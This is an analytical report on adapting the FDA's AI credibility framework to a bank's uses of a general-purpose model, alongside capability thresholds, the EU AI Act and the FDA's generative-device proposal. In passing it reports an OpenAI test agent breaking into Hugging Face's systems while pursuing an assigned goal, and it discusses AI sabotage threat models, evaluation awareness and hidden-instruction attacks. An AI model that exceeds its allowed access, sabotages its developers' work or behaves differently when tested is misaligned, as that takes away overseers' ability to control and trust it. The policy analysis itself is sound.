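The FDA received more than 100 comments on its draft guidance. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA’s AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes several that also matter for using the method elsewhere.

One complaint was that the risk levels are unclear. The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that works on drug development, asked the FDA to clarify the risk matrix. PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, supported the general approach but wanted more detail on how the agency would assess model risk. The FDA could reply that no fixed boundary would suit every medicine, and that a company can settle the details in an early meeting. The 0.1 margin for AIM-NASH came about in roughly this way. PathAI justified it by how much expert pathologists differ from one another, and the EMA accepted the justification. Settling details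 this way requires a regulator to talk to. A bank that borrowed the method would have to set its own boundaries, or find an outsider who could challenge them.

PhRMA also asked how human review affects the risk rating, and how the FDA would treat a system made of several models. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* calls these questions a fair summary of what the framework does not yet answer. The best answer is probably to test the whole system, with and without the human reviewer. AIM-NASH contains several models, some of which identify tissue features while others turn them into scores. PathAI tested the models' combined output and then added the pathologists, so readers can see how much their review changed the result. The bank could do the same with its chat assistant, but it would be harder because the assistant can give any answer, whereas AIM-NASH gives four scores on short scales. The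 bank would need some way to judge which answers were wrong.

The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy asked which kinds of risk the FDA meant. The draft's examples concern harm to patients, but its scope seems to include damage to the information behind a regulatory decision. With AIM-NASH, for example, a wrong biopsy score may not harm the trial participant, but enough wrong scores could help an ineffective drug reach the market. The FDA's terms can cover this risk if the company considers the patients who would eventually take the drug. A company that considers only the trial participants will rate the risk too low.

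BIO, which represents biotechnology companies, pointed out that sponsors often use models from outside vendors and do not have full access to them. It asked the FDA to find a way to get the information it needs while protecting trade secrets. Qualification partly solves this problem, because PathAI could take the evidence about its own model directly to the regulators. The same arrangement could help a bank that knows little about how its provider trained a general-purpose model. But the EMA's opinion is valid only for a fixed version of AIM-NASH in one context of use. Under the same limits, the bank's provider would need separate evidence for each of the bank's four uses, and more for its other customers' uses.

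A more basic worry is that sponsors rate the risk of their own models, and a lower rating means less work for them. Al-Faruque reports no complaints about this, perhaps because many of the groups he quotes represent companies that would do the rating. BIO asked the FDA to state that models with little or no risk need no credibility plan or report. That would save effort on trivial uses, but a company could then avoid scrutiny by rating its model low risk, and the FDA might never see the reasoning behind the rating.

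In medicines, the regulator can challenge the rating. The review of AIM-NASH shows how useful an independent reviewer can be. The EMA sent PathAI two lists of issues, asked for error rates that the first analysis had left out, and agreed a more precise context of use. PathAI had a strong reason to cooperate because it needed the EMA's approval. A bank that rates its own chat assistant may have no independent reviewer whose approval it needs.

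## Defining the use of a system that has no fixed use

The bank has to write down what it uses the model for before it can rate or test anything. All four uses run on the same licensed model, so a description of the software would be identical for each. The bank therefore has to describe each use by the decisions it makes with the model's output.

### Three uses the bank can define

The bank can write a context of use for the drafted replies, the fraud alerts and the account freezes much as a sponsor would for the FDA.

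| | Drafting replies | Ranking fraud alerts | Freezing accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | What should the bank write back to this customer? | Which alerts should staff open first? | Should the bank freeze this account now? |
| Model's role | Reads the customer's message and the account notes, and drafts a reply | Reads the alerts that the bank's detection rules raise, and puts them in order | Reads recent payments and logins, and freezes the account if it looks compromised |
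| Scope and other evidence | An employee edits the draft with the account record open and decides what to send | Staff investigate each alert they open and decide whether it is fraud | The model alone decides, and nobody reviews the freeze |
| Outside the context | Deciding complaints or refunds | Closing alerts | Business accounts; closing an account for good |

The last row is not part of the FDA's definition, but a general-purpose model needs it because its use can change, unlike that of a camera system that checks fill levels. The model that drafts replies could start approving refunds as soon as an employee pasted in a complaint and asked whether the bank owed the customer money. That would be a new question of interest, and the bank would have no evidence about how well the model answers it.

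The entry for fraud alerts should also state how far down the model's ranked list staff usually get. If the detection rules raise 1,000 alerts a day and staff have time to open 400, the model's ranking determines which 600 nobody reads, even though the bank describes the model as setting the order. The bank should revise the entry if staff start getting further down the list or less far.

The freezes are the easiest use to describe because the model does the whole job, as it does for Drug A. A clearly described use can be assessed, but it may still be unsafe. A later section covers how the bank should rate each use.

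### Why the chat assistant resists a definition

"Answers customers' questions" is too vague to serve as a context of use. The bank could try to make it more specific by reading a month of conversations and listing the topics. Perhaps 40 topics would cover 95% of what customers asked. But the list would describe only that month's customers, and the other 5% might include the conversations most likely to go badly.

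The topic of a question also doesn't identify the decision that depends on the answer. Two customers might ask how long a transfer takes, one out of curiosity and the other because she will lose a house purchase if the money arrives late. In the bank's other uses, the bank makes the decision and knows what it is, but customers using the chat make their own decisions and often don't mention them.

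Testing has the same problem. The FDA wants test data that match the context of use, which requires some idea of the inputs the model will receive. Suppose the assistant answers 99% of account questions correctly and 70% of all other questions, and the bank has set an acceptance criterion of 95%. If account questions make up 95% of the total, the assistant gets just under 98% right and passes, but the same assistant gets about 87% right and fails if they make up 60%. Without a defined use, the bank has no basis for choosing either mix, so it can learn very little from an overall accuracy figure.

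Three different things make the list of uses impossible to complete, and they call for different responses.

Users often find new uses for a system. A customer who has had a good answer about a card fee may go on to ask for help with a letter to a landlord. The customer is doing nothing wrong, and the bank will eventually see the new use in its records and can decide whether to allow it. But customers will rely on the answers before the bank has assessed them.

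Misusers choose harmful uses and usually have a reason to hide them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has extended its ban on weapons work after repeated attempts to use Claude to develop instructions and control software for weapons, according to a Russian-language news report in The Insider, *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude*. Anthropic also found staff and contractors of Russian state media using Claude to prepare material for outlets such as RT and Sputnik, and blocked four accounts. Preparing news copy is an ordinary task for a language model. Anthropic objected to who was asking and for what purpose, neither of which would appear in an honest-looking description of the task.

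An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of steps it chooses itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, an agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* presents this as a case of a model breaking rules while pursuing an assigned goal. A tester could have written an accurate, detailed description of the exercise's purpose without mentioning another company's servers. The bank would face a smaller version of this problem if it told an agent to "resolve this fraud alert". The agent might message the customer, reverse a payment or freeze a relative's account, and each step involves a decision that the bank never wrote down.

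### Assessing each deployment separately

One option is to assess every deployment and make no claim about the underlying model. This is closest to the FDA's method and works well for the drafted replies, the fraud alerts and the freezes.

The main choice is how finely to divide the uses. The bank could treat all drafted replies as one context of use, or separate replies about card fees from replies to bereaved families. Broad contexts take less work to test, but the average result can be good even when results for a small group of cases are poor. Testing narrower contexts separately would reveal those poor results, but each context needs its own test data. A reasonable rule is to separate part of a use when its consequences are more serious or staff have less other evidence to check the output against.

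Some faults belong to the model and not to any one deployment. If the model tends to follow instructions hidden in documents pasted into it, every deployer has this problem, and each has to discover it alone. If 200 banks use the model to decide which accounts to freeze, and an update makes it flag too many, all 200 may freeze innocent customers' accounts on the same morning. Each bank's assessment would cover only its own customers, and nobody would have considered the combined effect.

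Some harm also happens where there is no deployment to assess. The agent that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing it, before any deployer could have written a context of use. Someone who steals a model will not submit an assessment. A developer's own use of a model can also be risky. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) focuses its near-term concern about sabotage mainly on AI systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, because these could influence how the companies train later systems and what evidence they see about safety.

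This approach therefore works for a deployer with a well-defined job for the model, but not for the chat assistant. It also doesn't require the provider to show anything about the model it sells.

### Restricting the use and assessing inside the limits

The bank could also narrow the use until it is possible to describe. Driving automation engineers do this with an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. SAE International, the engineering society that standardised the term, includes road type, area, weather and time of day among the possible conditions. A company might design a system to drive only on mapped motorways, in daylight and below a certain speed. When the car is about to leave those conditions, the driver takes over or, at higher levels of automation, the car brings itself to a safe stop.

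A company that makes a self-driving car only has to show that the car drives well within a defined set of conditions, and that it detects when it is leaving those conditions and responds safely. A bank would need evidence for both claims about its chat assistant, and the second is much harder to support for a chat assistant than for a car.

The limits can come from a contract, a policy or the technology. For example, from 12 November 2026, Anthropic's revised usage policy will require high-risk uses of Claude in health, law and finance to have a human with the authority to review and change its recommendations, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*. If the bank's model were Claude and the policy counted an account freeze as a high-risk financial use, the bank would have to add a reviewer for freezes and write a new context of use. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about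 abusing Claude AI?* reports that the policy also has controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions autonomously, so it limits some of what agents may do as well as what people may ask for.

A policy works on people who read it and intend to follow it. Employees who misuse the drafting tool out of carelessness may well stop when the bank tells them to, but a fraudster won't. Enforcement is a separate problem that belongs with monitoring.

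Technical limits don't depend on the user's cooperation. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described plans for four layers of protection against dangerous misuse: controls on who gets which kind of access, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower but more thorough monitoring of both, and a search for successful *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The bank could put a similar classifier in front of its chat assistant to block questions unrelated to banking.

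Suppose customers hold 200,000 conversations a month and 20,000 of them go outside banking. A classifier that catches 95% of those would still let 1,000 through. If it also wrongly stopped 2% of the banking conversations, it would block 3,600 of them. The bank could reduce either number by making the classifier stricter or looser, but this would usually increase the other.

The filter's great advantage is that it has a fixed job. Its question of interest is "Is this question about the bank's products?" The bank can collect real conversations, have staff label them and measure how often the filter is wrong. Restricting the chat assistant therefore turns part of an undefined problem into one the FDA's method can handle.

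The comparison with cars fails at the edge of the domain. A car can use a map to find out whether it is on a motorway, and nobody deliberately disguises the weather. People can disguise a question, and even an honest question may not fall clearly inside or outside the domain. "Can my husband see what I spend from our joint account?" is a banking question by any sensible definition, so a topic filter would not and should not exclude it. But it may come from someone planning to leave a violent partner, for whom a wrong answer could be very dangerous.

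Limits on what the assistant can do are more dependable than limits on what people can say to it. If the bank doesn't connect the assistant to its payment system, the assistant can't use that system to move money, however someone words the request. Restricting access is also the best available limit on agents, because the bank doesn't have to predict which steps an agent will choose. But the restrictions can fail in practice, as the Hugging Face break-in shows: a test environment may not contain an agent as its developer intended.

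If a bank tightens all these limits far enough, it will be able to assess its assistant well, but the assistant will be rather poor. Some of the value of a general-purpose model lies in uses that nobody planned, so each restriction loses some of that value, and a competitor may decide not to impose it.

### Starting from the harm

The remaining approach starts from a harm instead of a use. The developer picks an unacceptable harm, works out how an AI system could cause it, and tests whether the model has the ability to do so. A *threat model* describes who or what could cause the harm, and by what route. A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy, or a law, requires more safeguards or evidence.

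*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes policies in which a company identifies catastrophic threats, tests its models for the abilities those threats require, and prepares safeguards for each level of ability. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Only four companies had published one when the rubric was written, but 11 had followed Anthropic by the time the Centre for the Governance of AI published its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

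OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the best-known example of a threshold scheme, has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk of severe harm that is plausible, measurable, new compared with what was possible with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

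Each category has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. For instance, a model reaches High in the biological and chemical category if it gives meaningful help to a novice (someone with only basic technical training) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys the model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

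This is almost the reverse of the FDA's approach, which excludes risk intrinsic to the model from the rating. The FDA's guidance also doesn't cover cybersecurity risk, though it advises sponsors to consider it. OpenAI's thresholds concern something much closer to intrinsic risk, because a model can reach the Critical threshold even if it is only on OpenAI's own computers and has no customers.

The evidence required also differs, because the FDA's sponsor has to show that a model does its job reliably, whereas a developer who wants to stay below a threshold has to show that the model can't do something. A low success rate is weak evidence of that. A model that succeeds at a cyberattack in one attempt out of ten is not dependable, but an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. The model may also have performed below its real ability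 in the test. When this is possible, OpenAI's framework calls for better ways of drawing out the ability or for a cautious upper estimate of it.

Anthropic has partly returned to considering use. Version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, lists four "capability or usage" thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and the fourth covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage and make a later catastrophe much more likely. A capable system reaches the fourth threshold only if people also rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. The reliance condition resembles the FDA's model influence. Anthropic presumably had to include use here, because a system can't sabotage work that it has no part in.

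The policy is also less binding than a list of thresholds may suggest. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans next to more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, such as making a strong argument that the systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. It does not commit to following those recommendations alone, because if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Even if that reasoning is right, it leaves no developer obliged to meet the strictest requirements.

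### Where capability thresholds fall short

A threshold helps only if the developer can tell when a model has reached it. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. This was sensible because the quality of the safeguards then depended less on an uncertain judgment about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

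OpenAI met the same difficulty with a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. The company acted on its doubt about Astra before settling the question, but it did not do so with the agent that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that monitoring was not running on that model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. When safeguards depend on an estimate of ability, an underestimate can leave a model without the safeguards it needs.

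OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which no longer fits the systems the company is building. The 2025 version treated "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions leading to severe harm without human direction, as a subject for research and gave it no High or Critical thresholds of its own. It did require a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) if the model was already High or Critical in a tracked category. The thresholds therefore dealt least directly with agents choosing their own steps, one of the three reasons why nobody can list every use.

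Replacing uses with harms doesn't remove the problem of incomplete lists either. The developer no longer has to think of everything people might do with a model, but it must instead think of every route to catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the assumption of completeness explicit by including "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the eight claims in its argument about misalignment. This is better than leaving the claim unstated, because a critic can dispute it by describing a missing route. The list of catastrophes is also likely to be much shorter than the list of uses, but no test result can show that it is complete.

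For the bank, the larger limitation is that these policies concern disasters. If the chat assistant misstates a deadline and a customer loses $40,000, the loss is very serious for the customer but nowhere near hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this bar high on purpose and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms. A model could therefore be below every capability threshold and still give terrible advice about overdrafts. The bank should want to know that its provider has tested for catastrophic abilities, but it can't use the result as evidence that the assistant answers customers correctly.

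### Two kinds of trigger in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases some duties on the model and others on how it is used.

The duties that depend on the model fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and whose effects could spread widely through the EU. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations). A provider whose model exceeds this threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

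Training compute is a practical trigger because a developer can estimate it before training is finished, without knowing how the model will be used, and a model can't change the figure by performing badly in a test. But compute is only a rough measure of ability. According to OpenAI's framework, advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than earlier methods needed, so a model below the compute threshold today may be more capable than one that was above it a few years ago.

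The Act's high-risk tier covers certain safety components of products, and AI systems intended for a list of sensitive purposes in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. Whether a system falls in the tier depends on its "intended purpose", which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This is close to the FDA's context of use, but a context of use is the starting point for a rating, whereas an intended purpose on the Act's list puts a system in the high-risk tier unless an exception applies.

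The main triggers now look like this:

| Scheme | What triggers the duty | What the developer or provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably protected targets | Meet set standards of security, and have safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
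| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | The model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |
| Anthropic, sabotage | Ability, together with heavy reliance and extensive access | Report on capabilities, monitoring and overall risk |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations of training compute | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack |
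| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An intended purpose on the Act's list, or a role as a safety component | Manage risks, control data quality, keep records, allow human oversight, show suitable accuracy |

The Act's list of high-risk purposes includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The bank's fraud alerts and freezes would probably fall outside that entry, even though a wrongful freeze can leave someone unable to pay the rent. An assessor following the FDA would consider the harm and how much the decision depends on the model. The lawmakers behind the Act made much of that judgement in advance, for whole categories of use. Their list gives companies more certainty, but it can miss a serious use that resembles a harmless one.

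The Act partly addresses invented uses by placing responsibility on whoever gives a system its new purpose. If the bank took a general-purpose system that was not high-risk and began using it to decide who gets an overdraft, the bank could become the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties of that role. This rule works between companies but doesn't cover the bank's customers, because someone who uses the chat assistant for a private purpose isn't a deployer under the Act and takes on no duties by inventing a use.

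Companies have begun to connect their own policies to these rules. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices align with the Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and with California's law on frontier models. This may help a deployer such as the bank, which could ask its provider for the evidence behind those public documents before signing a contract.

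### A narrower job for the chat assistant

The bank can use more than one approach. It can assess the drafted replies, the fraud alerts and the freezes as separate deployments, and ask the provider for its findings on dangerous capabilities, which no single bank could realistically produce. For the chat assistant, restriction is the only one of the three approaches that gives the bank something specific to test.

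A restricted version might have the question of interest "What do the bank's published terms and help pages say about this customer's question?" The assistant's role would be to find the relevant passage and explain it. It would have no access to payments or account settings and would pass other questions to staff. The bank could then collect a sample of real questions, have employees write correct answers from the same pages and set an acceptance criterion. It could test the filter separately and check whether the assistant passes to staff any out-of-scope questions that the filter lets through.

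The bank would still not know what decisions its customers base on the answers, and some conversations would get past the limits. If it wanted to keep the assistant open to any question, it would need more general evidence, perhaps from a *competency assessment*, which samples a system's knowledge and behaviour much as examiners test a clinician. Until it has such evidence, the bank can reasonably claim credibility only for the restricted assistant.

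## The FDA's proposal to test generative AI for competence

Some makers of medical devices have the same problem as the bank. They want to sell software that discusses whatever symptoms a patient brings up, and nobody can list those conversations in advance. FDA's device centre published the agency's early thinking about such products on 18 August 2026, in a discussion paper called *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, so the term includes the language models behind chat assistants. The paper is the closest thing to a trial of the drug guidance's method on open-ended systems, because the same agency applies a similar grid to them.

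The paper asks outsiders 26 questions, and responses were due by 19 October. It is not draft or final guidance, and the FDA states that it sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has said that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents came out several years later, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

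### Activity and consequence

The FDA would rate each function of a device on two scales. The first is the activity it performs, with four levels:

- giving information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease
- giving information that directs an action, such as urging a patient to seek emergency care
- taking action under a clinician's supervision
- taking action with full autonomy

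The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a firm that prepares device applications, includes several of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash rates low, while advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to hospital rates high, although both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection rates lower than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

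Covington calls this grid conceptually similar to the one in the drug guidance. The consequence scales are close, but activity differs from model influence because it measures how far the software itself goes towards acting. Drug A's model has high influence, yet it would probably count only as giving information that directs an action. If staff added an independent blood test, the model's influence would fall, but its activity would stay the same.

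Activity is easier to rate for an open-ended system, because a developer can see from the design whether the software can place an order or only talk. But the rating leaves out what other information the user has. The FDA partly makes up for this on the other scale, where functions for patients may rate higher because patients often can't check the output. In the drug guidance, being unable to check the output would affect influence instead, since consequence there depends only on the decision. An assessor who uses both documents could easily count the same weakness twice.

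*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two scales with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Lenz reasons that more autonomy means less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to do harm. This is usually right, but a patient alone at home with bad advice may be in more danger than one whose doctor checks each automatic prescription, even though the advice has the lower activity level.

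Conversations are harder to classify because a chat may begin with general information and end with an instruction, so the FDA would consider how a realistic conversation develops. It would also judge by substance, so an instruction would still count as one if the assistant added "talk to your doctor". The bank's assistant could also move from information to instruction. A customer asks how a fixed-term account works, and three messages later asks whether to move her savings into it today. If the assistant answers yes, it has directed an action, even if the page carries a line about seeking financial advice.

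The FDA suggests that the evidence could grow with the risk, but it doesn't specify how much or what type of evidence each region of the grid would need. The draft drug guidance at least describes what to expect at the two ends of its scale. Covington also finds it unclear how the FDA's grid relates to the three legal classes of medical device.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two scales but asks for objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It also warns that if a small change in the rating brings a large change in the requirements, companies will design around the boundary instead of the risk. All risk matrices have this boundary problem. Objective criteria would make ratings more consistent, but only requirements that rise gradually would remove the incentive to design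 around the boundary.

### Why the usual tests may not fit

The usual evaluation methods suit software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs. AIM-NASH, for example, takes a biopsy image and returns four scores. A generative device may accept almost any input, perform several tasks at once and answer similar questions differently. It can also change whenever someone alters the underlying model, the instructions or the safeguards, as Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains.

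There are better reasons for a new method than the one the FDA gives, which is that nobody can practically test every input a generative AI device might meet. Nobody tested AIM-NASH on every possible biopsy either, but PathAI could learn a lot from a sample because the cases came from the kind of trial in which the tool would be used, and each had a reference score. With an open-ended conversation, the developer may not know which questions people will ask, and several different answers may be acceptable. The patient's next message also depends on the device's last answer, so a developer can't simply replay old conversations to a new device.

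Another response is to limit the role of the generative part. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a device from UpDoc in which a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol runs underneath. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports can be true if UpDoc's device is cleared but not yet on sale. This kind of design is easier to test for the same reason as the bank's restricted assistant, and it sacrifices usefulness in the same way.

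### Benchmarking the device

For devices that can't be restricted so tightly, the FDA is considering a competency assessment. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* quotes the agency as saying that "clinicians are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". Medical schools and licensing bodies sample a doctor's knowledge and reasoning, then watch the doctor work. The FDA would assess devices in a similar way, in two stages.

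The first stage is benchmarking, in which the developer runs large numbers of standard tests without involving patients. The FDA lists ten elements, and the developer would use those that suit the device's intended use and risk.

| Area | Element | What the tests look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Whether the device sends people for urgent care in time, and neither too often nor too rarely |
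| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and gradual drift; needless refusals also count as failures |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Proficiency | Gathering information | Good follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
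| Proficiency | Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions |
| Proficiency | Communication | Clear language, empathy, undue pressure on the patient |
| Generalisation | Robustness | Consistency across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
| Generalisation | Subgroups | Performance across dialects, literacy levels and demographic groups |
| Agents | Taking actions | Noticing when a tool fails; stopping for a human before irreversible steps |

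Much of this table would apply to a bank with few changes. The bank's assistant should also recognise an emergency (such as a customer being defrauded), admit uncertainty and calculate correctly.

Developers would set their methods and acceptance criteria before testing, and the people grading the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Expert graders can notice subtle and contextual points that automated measures miss, according to *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), but they are slow and expensive. The FDA would therefore allow a language model to do the grading if it meets the same expectation of independence. Innolitics, which has argued for this since 2024, suggests that experts could label 1,000 reports out of 10,000 and a model trained on their labels could label the rest. However, a grading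 model from a different company may still have learned from much the same data as the device and could then miss the same errors, so experts should keep checking a sample of its grades.

The FDA is also considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare devices on the same test. If the questions are public, though, they can end up in a model's training data. Shared tests can also become too easy to distinguish good devices from very good ones, or fail to represent real patients.

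Lenz identifies a more basic gap, which is that acceptance criteria should come from the developer's design requirements, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA does suggest comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a median clinician. The median is a risky standard if the developer only counts errors. Suppose a median clinician gives a poor answer in 6 cases out of 100, none of them dangerous, and the device gives a poor answer in 4, one of which could kill the patient. Most people would choose the clinician, even though the device has the lower error rate.

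### Confirming the results in practice

Benchmark results may not show how the device performs with real patients, busy staff and hospital routines. The second stage, clinical confirmation, addresses this with five study designs, listed in order of increasing rigor and patient exposure. The last column applies each design to the bank's chat assistant.

| Design | In medicine | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
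| Retrospective evaluation | Run the device on real inputs from past patients | Put last year's customer questions to the assistant |
| Shadow deployment | Record the device's output during live care without letting it affect that care | Have the assistant answer live questions, but send customers only the staff's replies |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors present set cases | Testers pose as customers, including a fraudster and someone in distress |
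| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device on real cases | Experienced staff grade the assistant's answers to real customers |
| Prospective study | Follow new patients, sometimes assigning them to the device at random | Send some customers to the assistant and others to staff, then compare what happens to them |

The FDA accepts that some devices may not need a prospective study, and it asks for advice on sample sizes.

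The first two designs work well for a device that produces one output at a time. Mondaq reports that in 2026 the FDA gave Breakthrough status to two products that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. This status speeds up development and review but is not clearance. Researchers could record the drafts in secret and compare them with the radiologists' own reports.

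The bank learns much less from shadow deployment of its chat assistant. The customer never sees the assistant's answer and replies to the employee's instead. The bank can therefore grade the assistant's individual replies, but it can't find out whether the assistant would have led the customer somewhere harmful by the tenth message. The earliest design on the list that tests a whole conversation uses actors, who can only play situations that someone has thought of. To learn much about how the assistant handles long conversations, the bank would probably need to release it to a small group of real customers, with staff reading along.

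### The model behind the device

Many generative devices run on a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that another company usually develops. The FDA would assess the finished device, in the form its maker intends people to use. This is sensible because the device maker's instructions, reference documents, filters and interface all affect what the patient sees, so the same foundation model could give careful advice in one product and reckless advice in another.

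Testing the finished device also has limits, because its maker may know little about the foundation model's training data or architecture, which makes errors hard to trace. The FDA therefore raises the idea of a voluntary *master file*. The model's developer would give the agency information in confidence, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. The suggested contents include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its safeguards and a commitment to announce updates. The file would not authorise the model for any use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that each device maker would remain responsible for demonstrating safety and effectiveness.

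This is close to what BIO requested in its comments on the drug guidance. The main weakness is that the file is voluntary, and the FDA refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks openness could help a developer compete for medical customers. That may persuade a company that specialises in health care, but medical devices are probably a small market for the largest developers.

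The bank could ask its provider for the same information. Notice of updates would be especially valuable, because an update can immediately make the bank's own test results out of date. But with no agency to hold the provider's secrets in confidence, the provider would have to trust the bank and every other customer who asked to keep them. A financial supervisor could instead hold one file for all the banks that use the model.

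### What an examination can show

A doctor's examination answers let examiners infer that the doctor knows most of the syllabus, and the pass lets employers infer that the doctor will cope in practice, including in situations that no examiner thought of.

Examiners infer how well a candidate knows the whole syllabus from answers to a sample of questions. This can work even better for a model than for a person, because examiners could give a model 10,000 questions, ask each one 20 times and reword them all, which is far more testing than a person would accept. They need questions that were not in the model's training data.

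Passing an examination is much weaker evidence of how a model will perform in practice than of how a doctor will. Employers of doctors also rely on, among other things, years of supervised work and an ordinary understanding of people. Nobody tests whether a doctor realises that a patient who says "I'm fine" through clenched teeth is not fine. They can also reasonably expect a person who solves a hard problem to manage an easier version of it. A model may answer the hard question correctly but fail when it is rephrased, so examiners have to test things they could take for granted in a person.

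A further difficulty is that a model may be able to detect that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behave differently once it is in use. Doctors also know when they are sitting an examination, and some are more careful than usual that day, but colleagues then observe their work for years. Evaluation awareness affects tests of safety behaviour more than tests of knowledge, because a model that gives the right dose in a test must at least be able to work it out.

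The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" for a related reason. It argues that the word implies general, human-like ability, and it prefers tests of specific tasks under a defined intended use, such as gathering information about a patient or recognising when a case is urgent. The FDA's table already includes those tasks, and the FDA also ties its assessment to the intended use, so the two approaches would probably share many tests. They differ more in what a developer could claim afterwards. The Chamber's version is safer because the claim that a device "performed these tasks reliably under these conditions" doesn't encourage anyone to rely on it for something else. But testing a list of tasks can't establish how the device will handle other requests, which is the problem that led the FDA to consider competency.

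The bank could test how well an examination result applies to topics the examination did not cover. Suppose it has sorted customers' questions into 40 topics. It could use 30 to develop and examine the assistant, and hold back the other 10 for a separate test. If the assistant scores 96% on the 30 topics and 95% on the 10, the bank has some reason to expect similar results on other banking questions. If it scores 80% on the 10, the examination result is little evidence of how it will do on other topics. Even the better result would not show that the assistant gives good advice on divorce settlements, because all 40 topics came from banking.

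The FDA's proposal has the same limit. The agency writes that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", and a medical device always has an intended medical use, however broad. A competency assessment could therefore justify using a system for a wide range of tasks within one field, but not for whatever a customer asks.

### The comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice (RAPS, *GenAI*). They came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

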